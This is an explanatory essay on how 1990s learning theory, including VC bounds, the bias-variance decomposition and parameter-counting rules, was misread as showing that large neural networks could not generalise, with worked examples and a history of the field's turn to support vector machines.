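# How learning theory misjudged large neural networks, and what that means for AI forecasts

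## What a bound says and what a forecast says

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a program trained on examples will do well on new ones. Its best-known theorems relate performance on new examples to the amount of training data and the flexibility of the program. In the 1990s, many researchers took those theorems to mean that a neural network with far more adjustable numbers than training examples would fail on new data. Such networks later succeeded, even though the theorems are still correct.

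How did correct theorems lead to a wrong expectation? Is the same thing happening now when people cite newer theorems in limit arguments? These are arguments from theory that a kind of AI system cannot reach some ability. There is no finished theory of deep learning that answers these questions. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) were still arguing in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging.

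### Learning from examples

*Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, explains the usual set-up using cats and dogs as an example. People label pictures 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and the program has to learn to label other pictures. A neural network passes each picture through layers of arithmetic, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. These start at random values, and training changes them in many small steps, each of which shrinks the difference between the network's answers and the correct ones.

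Training error is how often the program is wrong on the examples it learned from, and test error is how often it is wrong on new examples from the same source. Practitioners can't check every possible picture, so they hold some labelled pictures back during training and count the program's mistakes on those. Ten thousand such pictures are enough to estimate the test error to within about a percentage point. A program generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on the training examples. A low test error on household photographs doesn't imply a low error on X-rays, which come from a different source.

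An example shows why the two errors can differ. Suppose an experimenter hangs weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kilograms from a spring and records how far it stretches. The spring stretches one centimetre per kilogram, but each reading is off, at random, by about a millimetre. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and a height, and misses most of the readings slightly. A curve of the ninth degree, y = w₀ + w₁x + … + w₉x⁹, has ten parameters, and exactly one such curve passes through all ten readings, which makes its training error zero.

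Now the experimenter hangs 1.5 kilograms from the spring. The line typically misses the true stretch by half a millimetre, which is better than a single reading, because the line averages over all ten. The curve typically misses by six millimetres. It has had to bend after every accident of measurement, and the bends are largest near the ends of the range. (In the middle, at 5.5 kilograms, it is usually within a millimetre or so.)

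This is overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples in a way that raises test error. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that statisticians came to use the word for both the close fit and the bad prediction, as if the second had to follow from the first, and that experience with neural networks has shown that it need not. Interpolation is a neutral word for fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels.

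Even in curve fitting, the number of parameters does not determine how well a model predicts new data. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fitted fifteenth-degree curves with a method that penalised higher powers of x more heavily, so that the fit used the high powers only when the low ones were not enough. On three test problems, with training sets of various sizes, the penalised curve matched or beat both a parabola and a fifteenth-degree curve without the penalty. The two fifteenth-degree curves have the same sixteen parameters and differ only in which values the fitting method tends to select for them.

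### What an upper bound guarantees

Researchers use held-out examples to measure test error after training. Theorists want a guarantee that follows from the training data and some property of the program. A generalisation bound is a theorem that provides such a guarantee, stating that test error is, with high probability, no higher than a given amount. According to the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), most such bounds add a complexity term to the training error, and this term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

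The simplest version takes only a few lines. Let the program choose among N rules, all fixed before anyone looks at the data, and let there be n training examples. For any one rule, the chance that its training error understates its test error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But the program picks a rule after seeing the data, and it may well pick the one that luck has flattered most. The proof therefore adds up the chances for all the rules, which gives at most N·e^(−2nε²). Set that equal to a small number δ, solve for ε, and the result is

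test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

which holds for all N rules at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Wilson gives a more general form, in which some rules can count for more than others.

With a thousand rules, ten thousand examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term comes to 2.2 percentage points. That is a useful guarantee. Now let the program have a million on-off switches, so that N is 2 to the power of a million. The extra term becomes 589 percentage points. It is perfectly true that the program will get fewer than 589% of its answers wrong, and perfectly useless to know it. Theorists call a bound of this kind vacuous. (Where a family contains infinitely many rules, a measure of capacity such as the VC dimension does the work of ln N.)

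The second calculation doesn't predict that the program will do badly, just as a courier who promises delivery within thirty days doesn't predict that it will take thirty days. The inequality holds whether the program's test error is 1% or 50%.

The number is so large because the formula has to cover the worst case. The formula uses only the training error, the number of rules, the number of examples and the required confidence, so it must hold for every possible source of data, including one where somebody labels the pictures by tossing a coin. On that source, a program with a million switches may be able to memorise all ten thousand training labels, but it will still be wrong half the time on new pictures. Any bound based on those quantities alone must allow for that fifty-point gap, however well the same program does on real cats and dogs. The typical case may be far better, but a worst-case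 formula cannot show whether it is.

The gap between a bound and the actual error can sometimes be measured. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters to sort handwritten digits into low and high, using 55,000 images. They then added random noise to the trained weights and computed a bound for the resulting networks that took the trained weights into account. The bound on their error was 16% to 22%, depending on the network, while their error on held-out images was about 3%. Even this informative bound was therefore five or six times too high, and they estimated that bounds that ignored the data would have been vacuous by several orders of magnitude.

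Better proofs can remove some of this slack, but perhaps not all of it. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) studies a standard method that chooses, from all the exact fits to the data, the one with the smallest weights. It shows that any bound of a common type must sometimes be very loose for this method, even when the method predicts well.

A large bound is a reason to expect failure only if the bound is roughly tight, meaning that the real error is close to it. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that if the standard bounds were roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should manage anything useful on new data. Tightness is a claim about real data and real training methods, so it needs its own evidence. A pessimist of the 1990s might have had such evidence. The curve through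 the spring readings is some evidence, as is any large network that somebody had trained and seen fail. But then the pessimism rests on those cases, and the theorem supports it much less than the theorem's certainty suggests.

### What a lower bound rules out

Some theorems do show that a result is impossible. A lower bound proves that the error can't fall below a certain level, and an impossibility theorem proves that no method of a certain kind can do a certain task. Neither money nor ingenuity can overcome these limits, but they hold only where the theorem applies.

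In Wilson's summary, the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, for example, show that every model is equally good on average over all datasets, if the datasets are drawn uniformly. For the cats and dogs, this means treating every possible assignment of labels to pictures as equally likely. The labels in the training set then carry no information about the rest, so every learner will be wrong on half of the unseen pictures on average. The proof is correct, but almost all of those assignments are patternless, whereas in real collections similar pictures tend to have the same label. Many people still concluded from the theorems that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Wilson notes that the field has instead moved towards one network design for nearly everything, and he attributes this to networks and real data both leaning towards simple patterns.

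Other lower bounds have a different limitation. They establish that for every learner there is some source of data on which it does badly, but not that anyone will ever meet that source. Dziugaite and Roy conclude only what results of this type support. They write that, because their networks have more parameters than training examples, no explanation that leaves out the data can account for the networks' generalisation. This rules out a class of explanations, but it doesn't imply that the networks generalise badly. Their test error was below 2% before the random disturbances.

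### Theorem, reading and forecast

A theorem is distinct from what researchers take it to imply about systems they might build. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Lafon and Thomas (2021), includes both. It presents the classical inequality, an upper bound on the largest gap between training and test error anywhere in a family of models, and explains that if the family is too large, the model that training selects "may generalize poorly". Shortly afterwards, with no further proof, it reports the stronger view that the field widely took from such results, that past a certain threshold "larger models are worse".

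Something similar happened to an equation that every student of statistics learns. It splits a method's expected squared error on new data into three parts. Over many repetitions of an experiment, these are the square of the method's bias (how far off its predictions are on average), its variance (how much they scatter) and the noise in the data. In the spring experiment the ninth-degree curves would average out to the true straight line, so their bias is zero and all of their excess error is variance. The equation holds for any method, but people usually take it to mean that bias and variance trade off, so that a more flexible model must have higher variance in exchange for its lower bias. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer, since the penalised curves described above, or an average over many models, can keep both low. He also quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training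 error "will typically generalize poorly". The word "typically" makes this a claim about how such models perform in practice, which only practical evidence could confirm.

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. To take an invented example, a researcher in 1995 could have said, "I am 90% confident that by the end of 2005 no network with more weights than training examples will hold the record on a public test of handwriting recognition." A theorem can be wrong only if there is a mistake in its proof. An interpretation of a theorem is harder to test, because whoever holds it can always say later that it applied only to the networks of the day, or to ordinary training methods. A forecast is right or wrong when the date arrives, and a series of forecasts gives a record that others can check.

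Calibration and the Brier score are enough to read such a record. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

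Suppose a forecaster predicts five times that some ability will not arrive by a given date, each time with 90% confidence, and is right three times. If the forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, each success scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and making the same five predictions with 60% confidence would have scored 0.24. Five cases are too few to establish anyone's calibration, but they show how heavily squared error penalizes misplaced confidence, since the two failures account for nearly all of the forecaster's score.

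The 95% in a generalisation bound, unlike the forecaster's 90%, is only the chance that the training examples were not a highly unrepresentative sample. It doesn't measure how likely real error is to come close to the bound, or how likely the next training method is to resemble the last, so a forecaster has to get those odds from somewhere else.

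## 1971 to 1992: the theory that tied a network's size to its data

The simple bound for N rules contains ln N, which makes it useless for a neural network. The weights can take any value, so the program has infinitely many rules to choose from and ln N is infinite. There are also infinitely many straight lines across a sheet of paper, yet a program that can only draw a straight line can't memorise ten thousand points, so the number of rules must be the wrong thing to count.

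Two mathematicians in Moscow found a better one in the 1960s. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved a result they had announced three years earlier in a three-page note. Their purpose was practical, although the paper's title mentions only events and probabilities. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the note already refers to learning algorithms, and that learning machines were a popular subject at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control at the time.

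### Counting labellings instead of rules

A straight line divides the points on a sheet of paper into those on one side, labeled +, and those on the other, labeled −. Three points that don't lie in a row can be labeled in eight ways, and a line can produce all eight. It can leave all three points on one side or separate any one from the other two, and either side can be the + side. Because lines can produce every labeling, theorists say that lines shatter these three points.

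Lines can't shatter any set of four points. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals cross, so no line can separate two opposite corners labeled + from the other two labeled −. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate that point, labeled −, from the rest, labeled +. The VC dimension of a family of models (named for Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the family can shatter, or label in every possible way. For lines in the plane it is 3. Lines can't shatter three points in a row, but the definition requires only one set of three that they can shatter.

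For a linear rule with n inputs, the VC dimension is n + 1, which is also the number of its parameters. For pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, both are 257. The two numbers are not equal for every kind of rule. Rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension.

A finite VC dimension sharply limits the number of labellings a family can produce. Lines can label r points in at most r² − r + 2 ways. That is 14 of the 16 possible labellings for four points, 92 of 1,024 for ten points, and 9,902 out of roughly 10³⁰ for a hundred. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that every family either can produce all 2^r labellings however large r becomes, or never produces more than r^n + 1, where n is the smallest number of points that the family cannot shatter.

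### Controlling every rule at once

The law of large numbers says that the error of one fixed rule on a sample approaches its true error as the sample grows. This is not enough to guarantee the performance of a trained rule, because training picks the rule after seeing the sample. Uniform convergence is a stronger property, under which the largest gap between sample error and true error across the whole family of possible rules shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

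Suppose this largest gap is three percentage points. Then whichever rule training picks, its test error is within three points of its training error. If training picks the rule with the lowest training error, that rule is also nearly the best available. Its test error is at most three points above its training error, which is no higher than the best rule's training error. The best rule's training error is at most three points above its test error, so the picked rule's test error is within six points of the best rule's. This argument is very general because it doesn't otherwise depend on how training works. The disadvantage is that the guarantee has to cover rules that training would never select. If one rule in the family memorises the sample and does badly elsewhere, the largest gap is large, even if training always avoids that rule.

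The proof deals with an infinite family by imagining another l examples from the same source, where l is the number of training examples. If some rule's training error is more than ε away from its true error, then at least half the time its error on the imagined examples will differ from its training error by more than ε/2. It is therefore enough to compare the two sets. Rules that label all 2l examples identically now count as one, so only m(2l) cases remain, where m is the largest number of labellings that the family can produce. For any one labelling, deal the 2l examples at random into two halves. The chance that the mistakes fall unevenly enough to create a gap of ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²l/8). Adding up these chances over all the labellings, and doubling the total for the first step, gives

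chance that some rule's gap exceeds ε ≤ 4·m(2l)·e^(−ε²l/8).

For lines in the plane and a gap of ten percentage points, the right-hand side is about 6,000 with 10,000 examples, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. With 20,000 examples it is 0.09, and with 25,000 it is 0.0003. The number of labellings grows only as a power of l while the other factor shrinks exponentially, so their product always approaches zero as l increases.

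This result holds for every source of data, but a particular problem has only one. The 1971 paper also contains an exact condition that depends on the source. It uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that the family can produce on a random sample of size l, averaged over samples. Uniform convergence holds if and only if this average divided by l goes to zero as l grows. In an artificial example, a family that can label any set of points in every way has infinite VC dimension, but if the source produces only ten distinct values, the family can produce at most 2¹⁰ labellings of any sample. The logarithm never exceeds ten, so the average divided by l goes to zero and uniform convergence holds.

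Infinite VC dimension therefore rules out a guarantee for all sources, but not success on one of them. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made the same restriction when they brought the theory into computer science. Their paper, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that finite VC dimension is the essential condition for "distribution-free" learning, which has to work whatever the source.

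### Vapnik's bound and the postal digits

By 1991 Vapnik was working at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where a strong group was building neural networks. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the theory for that audience. For yes-or-no questions, with probability at least 1 − η, every rule in the family satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln η) / l],

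where h is the VC dimension, l is the number of training examples and η is the allowed chance of failure. The formula has the same shape as the one for N rules, with h(ln(2l/h) + 1) doing the work of ln N. What matters most is the ratio l/h, the number of examples per unit of capacity.

When l/h is large, the added term is small and a low training error implies a low test error. Vapnik wrote that when l/h is small, even a training error of zero does not guarantee a low test error, and that it is then "necessary to control the VC-dimension of the learning machine". That control is necessary for the guarantee, though good predictions on a particular kind of data may not require it.

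His method for controlling it is structural risk minimisation. The researcher arranges models in nested families, from the least flexible to the most, and finds the lowest training error in each. The researcher then adds the bound's extra term to each error and chooses the family with the smallest sum. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 9,709 examples, that η is 0.05, and that families with VC dimensions of 50, 200 and 1,000 reach training errors of 30%, 10% and 2%. The added terms are 19, 34 and 64 percentage points, so the sums are 49%, 44% and 66%. The method selects the family with dimension 200, because the most flexible family has the highest sum despite having the lowest training error.

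Vapnik described three ways to build such a sequence from neural networks. The first is to add units to a hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs), which adds weights. The second is to blur the input pictures by varying amounts. The third is to limit the size of the weights by requiring the sum of their squares to stay below some value. Programmers do this with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. Every network in this third sequence has the same number of weights, so Vapnik was already proposing in 1991 to control capacity without making the network smaller, although he gave no figure for the resulting VC dimension. Bartlett later proved a theorem that connects the size of the weights to test error.

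The test case was reading handwritten and printed digits from a United States Postal Service database, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. People misread about 2.5% of these digits, and a network built by Vapnik's colleagues misread 5.1%. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues describe its design in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes input from a patch of five by five pixels, and 576 units covering different patches share the same 26 weights, so a stroke detector that is useful in one corner works everywhere in the image. With this sharing, the network's 98,442 connections need only 2,578 free weights.

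Vapnik did not calculate his bound for this network, but one can estimate it by using the number of free weights in place of the VC dimension, which nobody had determined. Then ln(2l/h) is 2.02, and with η set to 0.05 the numerator is about 7,786. Dividing by 9,709 gives 0.80, and the square root of that is 0.90. Le Cun and colleagues report a training error of 1.1%, on a slightly different division of the data, and adding it brings the bound to about 91%.

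For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a 3?", tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. The bound is therefore vacuous for a network that misread about one digit in twenty. The comparison is rough because the network chose among ten digits, which the formula doesn't strictly cover. Bringing the added term down to five percentage points would take about 10.3 million images. Vapnik also gave a version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare, but at this ratio of examples to weights it comes to more than 100%. He knew the bound was loose, and remarked that the worst rule in the family is likely to determine the size of the term.

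The bound therefore failed as an estimate on the very problem he chose to illustrate the theory, but the theory did better as a guide to design. Training with a special form of weight decay cut the error from 5.1% to 4.1%, and smoothing the input pictures cut it to 3.95%. The best result, 3.3%, came from a local version of the method, which fits a model to the neighbourhood of each new picture instead of using one model for all pictures. This version chooses both the width of the neighbourhood and the flexibility of the model.

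On 2,007 test images, these error rates correspond to about 102, 82, 79 and 66 mistakes. The difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is three images, which is too small to be meaningful. The improvement from 5.1% to 3.3% is probably real. It is some evidence that restraining a model helps, but not for counting weights, because the versions that scored 4.1% and 3.95% had the same architecture as the original network.

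### Ten examples per weight

Engineers wanted a simpler rule for how large a network to train on a given number of examples. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, suggested that the number of examples should be roughly the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 10%, that is about ten examples per weight.

They got the rule by "ignoring the constant and logarithmic factors" in two theorems, and those factors are large. A network with 18 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has about 1,000 weights. By the rule, it needs about 10,000 examples to reach a test error of 10%.

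Baum and Haussler proved that (32W/ε)·ln(32N/ε) examples are enough, where W is the number of weights, N the number of units that compute something and ε the target error. In this case, that is 3.1 million examples. If the network labels at least 95% of that many examples correctly, its test error is almost certainly below 10%, whatever source the examples come from. To prove this, they first showed that the VC dimension of a network of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1, is at most 2W·log₂(eN), where e is 2.718…, so it grows only a little faster than the number of weights. They then used a uniform convergence theorem to convert this dimension into a number of examples. Fewer examples may be enough, and they called the constant 32 an overestimate that they had not seriously tried to reduce.

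The lower bound does prove that training can fail with too few examples. It relies on a general theorem from *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer in which every unit connects to all the units of the next layer. For the network in the example, it is about 280 training examples. With fewer, for any training method there is some source of data on which the method has at least a 1% chance of ending with a test error above 10%, even though some choice of weights would label that source perfectly. The theorem still allows the method to succeed on that source in 99 attempts out of 100.

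The theorems don't settle whether a number of examples between 280 and 3.1 million is enough, and the upper figure is about ten thousand times the lower. The rule's 10,000 falls inside this range, but its support is practical. Baum and Haussler credited the figure of ten examples per weight to the engineer Bernard Widrow and wrote that it "appears to work fairly well in practice". They also proved that a training method that sets most weights to zero needs a number of examples closer to what the remaining weights require, so even in their theory the number needed did not depend only on the network's size before training. Their theorems cover only threshold units. The networks that engineers trained had smooth units, for which Baum and Haussler could only conjecture similar results.

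The rule greatly overestimated how much data the postal network needed. Le Cun and colleagues reported an error of 3.4% on their test set. Dividing the network's 2,578 weights by 0.034 gives about 76,000 training examples, and they had 9,840, roughly an eighth of that number. This doesn't contradict either theorem, but it suggests that postal digits are much easier to learn than the worst case, or that this training method avoids most of the bad functions the network could represent.

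The designers nevertheless explained their success by parameter counting. Their basic principle was to minimise the number of free parameters without losing too much computing power, and they reached the final design by pruning a network with four times as many parameters. A fully connected network powerful enough for the task, Le Cun and colleagues wrote, would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly". They had some grounds for this, since Le Cun's earlier experiments on simple digit pictures had shown that generalisation depends strongly on architecture. But they reported no results for a fully connected network trained on the postal images. Sharing weights also both reduces the number of parameters and builds in the knowledge that a digit remains the same digit when it moves a little to the left, and the result can't show which of these produced the low error.

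### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The statisticians' split of squared error into bias, variance and noise also relates flexibility to data, without using VC dimension. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied it to neural networks. To write it as an equation, fix an input x and let r be the best possible prediction there, which is the average of the true responses to x. Train the same method on many different training sets of the same size, and call its prediction f and the average of its predictions f̄. Then

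average of (f − r)² = (f̄ − r)² + average of (f − f̄)².

The left-hand side is the expected squared error, apart from noise that no method can predict. The right-hand side is the squared bias plus the variance. The equation comes from writing f − r as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − r), squaring it, and averaging over training sets. The cross term vanishes because it is a fixed number times f − f̄, which averages to zero by the definition of f̄. For example, if r is 10 and the method predicts 8 from half of the training sets and 14 from the other half, f̄ is 11. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 9, which add up to the expected squared error of (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

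The trade-off between bias and variance comes from experience with particular methods, not from the equation. Where it holds, bias falls and variance rises as flexibility grows. If bias falls quickly at first, their sum falls to a minimum and then rises. This is the U-shaped curve in textbooks, and the practical advice that goes with it is to choose the level of flexibility at the bottom of the U.

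Geman and colleagues looked for this pattern in experiments. In one, each training set had 100 points in a rectangle, and a wavy curve separated two classes. Adding hidden units lowered bias and raised variance, as they expected. The best network had 15 hidden units when the boundary was sharp, but only one when they blurred the boundary so that points near it could belong to either class. These networks were tiny. With only two inputs, the one with 15 hidden units had 61 weights.

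The other experiment used 1,200 digits handwritten by twelve people. To make the task harder, the experimenters flipped each pixel between black and white with a probability of 20%. They trained each network on 200 images and measured its errors on 600 others. A network with four hidden units showed a clear U-shaped error curve, but with training time on the horizontal axis. Its error on the held-back images was lowest after about 100 steps and then rose, while its error on the training images kept falling.

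The results for network size were less consistent. As the number of hidden units grew, bias fell and variance mostly rose, but variance dipped for the largest networks. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to incomplete training and to their practice of stopping each network at its best point in training. They may have been right, especially since the largest network, with 24 hidden units, had only ten training runs, compared with fifty for the others. Variance also falls at large sizes in what researchers later called double descent, but one dip in one experiment is not enough evidence to identify it.

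All of these digit networks had more weights than training images. With 256 pixels, a constant input to each unit and ten outputs, a network with one hidden unit has 277 weights, and one with 24 hidden units has 6,418. The best of them did poorly, with an error rate of around 40%. The best results were about the same for a much older method that has no weights and compares each new image with the most similar training images. A shortage of data therefore explains both results at least as well as an excess of weights does.

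Geman and colleagues concluded from this dilemma that the neural networks of the time were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", and that faster or more parallel computers would not help. They argued that a method that assumes little about its task has low bias and hence high variance, which only more data can reduce. Pictures and sounds have so many dimensions that no realistic training set comes close to covering the possibilities, so the program must extrapolate, and a general-purpose method extrapolates more or less arbitrarily. They thought the designer must therefore build the important regularities into the machine.

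They supported this with another experiment on the digits, this time without the flipped pixels. The method that looks up similar images did much better when they stopped comparing images pixel by pixel and instead measured how far one digit has to bend to match another. It also beat the neural network. This is good evidence that the right built-in assumptions help when there are 200 training images. The postal network, with its shared weights, also suggests that such assumptions help.

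The conclusion "largely inadequate" depends on two more premises that don't follow from the decomposition. The first is that a network's hidden layers are not especially good at finding regularities. Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect these layers to do much better than other flexible methods, and their small experiments supported this view. The second is that there will never be enough data. They wrote that a training set large enough for recognizing handwritten characters in every style, size and lighting "exists only in theory". They conceded that the sample sizes calculated from VC theory were worst-case and not tight, but they still thought that large samples would be necessary because the methods assume so little about the task. The second premise is a forecast about how much data people will collect and how efficiently networks will use it, and they gave it no date or probability.

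## 1992 to 2006: how the theory became a case against large networks, and what already contradicted it

Within a few years, the pessimism that Geman and colleagues had argued for at length was circulating as short sayings. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, listed some that they often heard from neural network researchers. One was that nobody should use a network with more parameters than data points. Another, which they credited to "CMU folklore" (from Carnegie Mellon University), was that each parameter can comfortably store 1.5 bits of information, and that a network with more storage than this will tend to memorise its data. They wrote that few researchers trusted such exact figures, but that most believed a network had to have fewer parameters than there were examples in common datasets.

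As late as 2000, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, called it the conventional wisdom that networks with too many hidden units generalise poorly. They linked this belief to VC theory, since a network with more free parameters has a larger VC dimension.

Both papers set out to refute the belief, so they may overstate how firmly it was held. But Le Cun and colleagues, who had good reason to favor neural networks, had already relied on it to explain why their postal network needed shared weights.

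The rule goes beyond the theorems because it predicts failure when examples are scarce relative to the VC dimension, whereas Vapnik's bound only fails to give a useful guarantee there. Specialists knew the difference. Lawrence and colleagues thought VC bounds were probably too conservative, because they hold for every source of data and every training method. Sarle's FAQ for neural network users cited a theorem that networks with one hidden layer approach the best possible error on any source, provided that the hidden layer grows at the right pace as the training set grows. That condition is sufficient for success on every source, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a limit on network size.

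Meanwhile the theoretical figures got worse as later theorists studied the smooth units that Baum and Haussler's theorems had left out. They found that the VC dimension of networks with these units can grow with the square of the number of weights, as Kowalczyk and Ferra note in *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*. The postal network had 2,578 weights, and the square of that is 6.6 million, several hundred times the number of training images.

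None of these statements gives a date or a probability, so none can be scored as a forecast. The researchers also wrote nothing as strong as the later claim that learning theory had proved large networks could not work.

### The fear that training would get stuck

A second theoretical objection concerned training rather than performance on new examples. Training lowers the error in small steps, like a walker in fog who looks for the valley floor by always stepping downhill. The walker may end up in a hollow halfway down the mountain, which mathematicians call a local minimum. If the error is a convex function of the weights, meaning roughly that it forms a single bowl, it has no such hollows, but a neural network's error is not convex.

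Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest turned a version of this worry into a theorem in 1988. Their network has any number of inputs and only three threshold units, two in the hidden layer and one for the output. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights labels every example in a given list correctly. A fast method that always decided this would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof translates one of these problems into training examples. The problem is to divide people into two groups so that no committee on a given list falls entirely within one group.

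The theorem concerns perfect fits to the worst training set that anyone could construct. It doesn't imply that pictures of digits are hard to fit, or that a fit to 98% of them is hard to find. It also fixes the size of the network in advance, though switching to a more powerful kind of network can make training easier, as Blum and Rivest showed with an example.

With enough hidden units, a network can fit its training set perfectly without any search. Given m different training pictures, we can turn each into a single number by multiplying its pixels by a fixed set of random numbers and adding up the results, then sort the pictures by that number. We then give the network m − 1 threshold units, each of which switches on between one picture's number and the next, and set each unit's output weight to the next picture's label minus the previous one's. If the output starts at the first picture's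 label, it steps through all the others correctly. This network would probably do badly on new pictures, but it shows that fitting the training set is hard only when units are scarce. Lawrence and colleagues cite a related 1992 theorem about ordinary training, that a network with one hidden layer and m − 1 hidden units has no local minima when it learns from m different inputs.

Anyone who took both objections seriously therefore had a reason to remove weights, to avoid overfitting, and a reason to add them, to avoid local minima.

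Practitioners mostly didn't worry about local minima. Lawrence and colleagues collected sayings about them, including that they are "very rare" and that training often finds the best weights. They tested these claims using a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. The teacher labelled 2,000 random inputs, and they trained "student" networks with between 10 and 50 hidden units to reproduce the labels. Every student was at least as large as the teacher, so each could in principle have reached zero training error, but none did, even after 500,000 updates.

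The practitioners were therefore wrong about finding the best weights, but this hardly mattered because the remaining error was tiny. On average, the larger students came closer to a perfect fit than students of the teacher's own size. Training did get noticeably worse when the experimenters gave the teacher larger weights, which made its rule more complicated. Ordinary training worked on many problems because good weights were enough and were easy to reach, though it remained unclear why they were so easy to reach. The statistician Cosma Shalizi still found this surprising in 2023, in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc*, a set of notes he has kept since about 2001.

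### The turn to support vector machines

In the early 1990s Vapnik and some of his colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed a method that avoids both objections, the support vector machine. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest examples. A formula called a kernel lets it compare the examples as if they had many more dimensions than the original inputs. Training is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many dimensions, so a strict limit on parameters would have ruled out these machines along with large neural networks. Theorists accepted them because the guarantee could depend on the width of the margin instead.

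Researchers moved to the new method quickly. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the previous five years. They reported that in 2000 the organisers of the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), had pointed out that the words "neural networks" in a paper's title were correlated with rejection, while "support vector machines" was correlated with acceptance. They gave no figures, and the correlation could also have arisen if the best researchers had already changed subject. Shalizi remembers neural networks "virtually disappearing" in those years from the proceedings of a conference named after them. He felt very old-fashioned when he included them in a course in 2008,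 and he dropped them the next year.

Yann LeCun, who designed the postal network, blames theory for the field's turn away from neural networks. In a 2026 interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he said that support vector machines and probabilistic methods had pushed neural networks aside until they became a "topic of mockery". By his account, the networks performed very well, but people stopped working on them because the theory was unsatisfactory. He had been more specific in 2017, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a prize lecture. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that Rahimi's kind of attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, because their non-convex error functions came with no guarantee of convergence. This was the objection about training, and he didn't mention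 overfitting or the number of weights, although later accounts tended to blame VC theory.

LeCun is not a neutral witness, since the field neglected his own work. A conversation quoted in Liu (2024), *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, gives his account some support. In it, an interviewer tells Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, about working with Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on probabilistic methods. In about 2003, the interviewer recalls, Koller told him that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were so ad hoc that the two of them shouldn't focus on them. If the interviewer remembered this correctly some eighteen years later, at least one prominent researcher knew that the networks were ahead and still preferred other methods.

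Other causes had little to do with theory. Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed that training a network well took "arcane black magic". Support vector machines were easier to train and also accurate. On MNIST, a public set of 70,000 handwritten digits, the best support vector machine in their comparison and a network with shared weights each misread 0.6% of the test images when trained with the same kind of artificial distortions. They wrote that ordinary networks performed about as well as other methods that ignore the layout of the image. Because the methods were similarly accurate, it was reasonable to choose the one that was easier to run.

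Computers were slow, too. Liu also quotes Norvig, who recalled trying a neural network as a graduate student in the 1980s. After it ran overnight and for another day without reaching an answer, he and his friends went back to other methods. Simard and colleagues estimated that their hardware was about thirty times faster than that of eight years before, and gave this as one possible reason why a fully connected network with one hidden layer now misread 1.1% of the digits when a similar one had earlier misread 1.6%. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, adds that neural networks needed large amounts of computing power and training data, both of which were scarce. It also describes a wider slump that VC theory can't explain, in which combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999.

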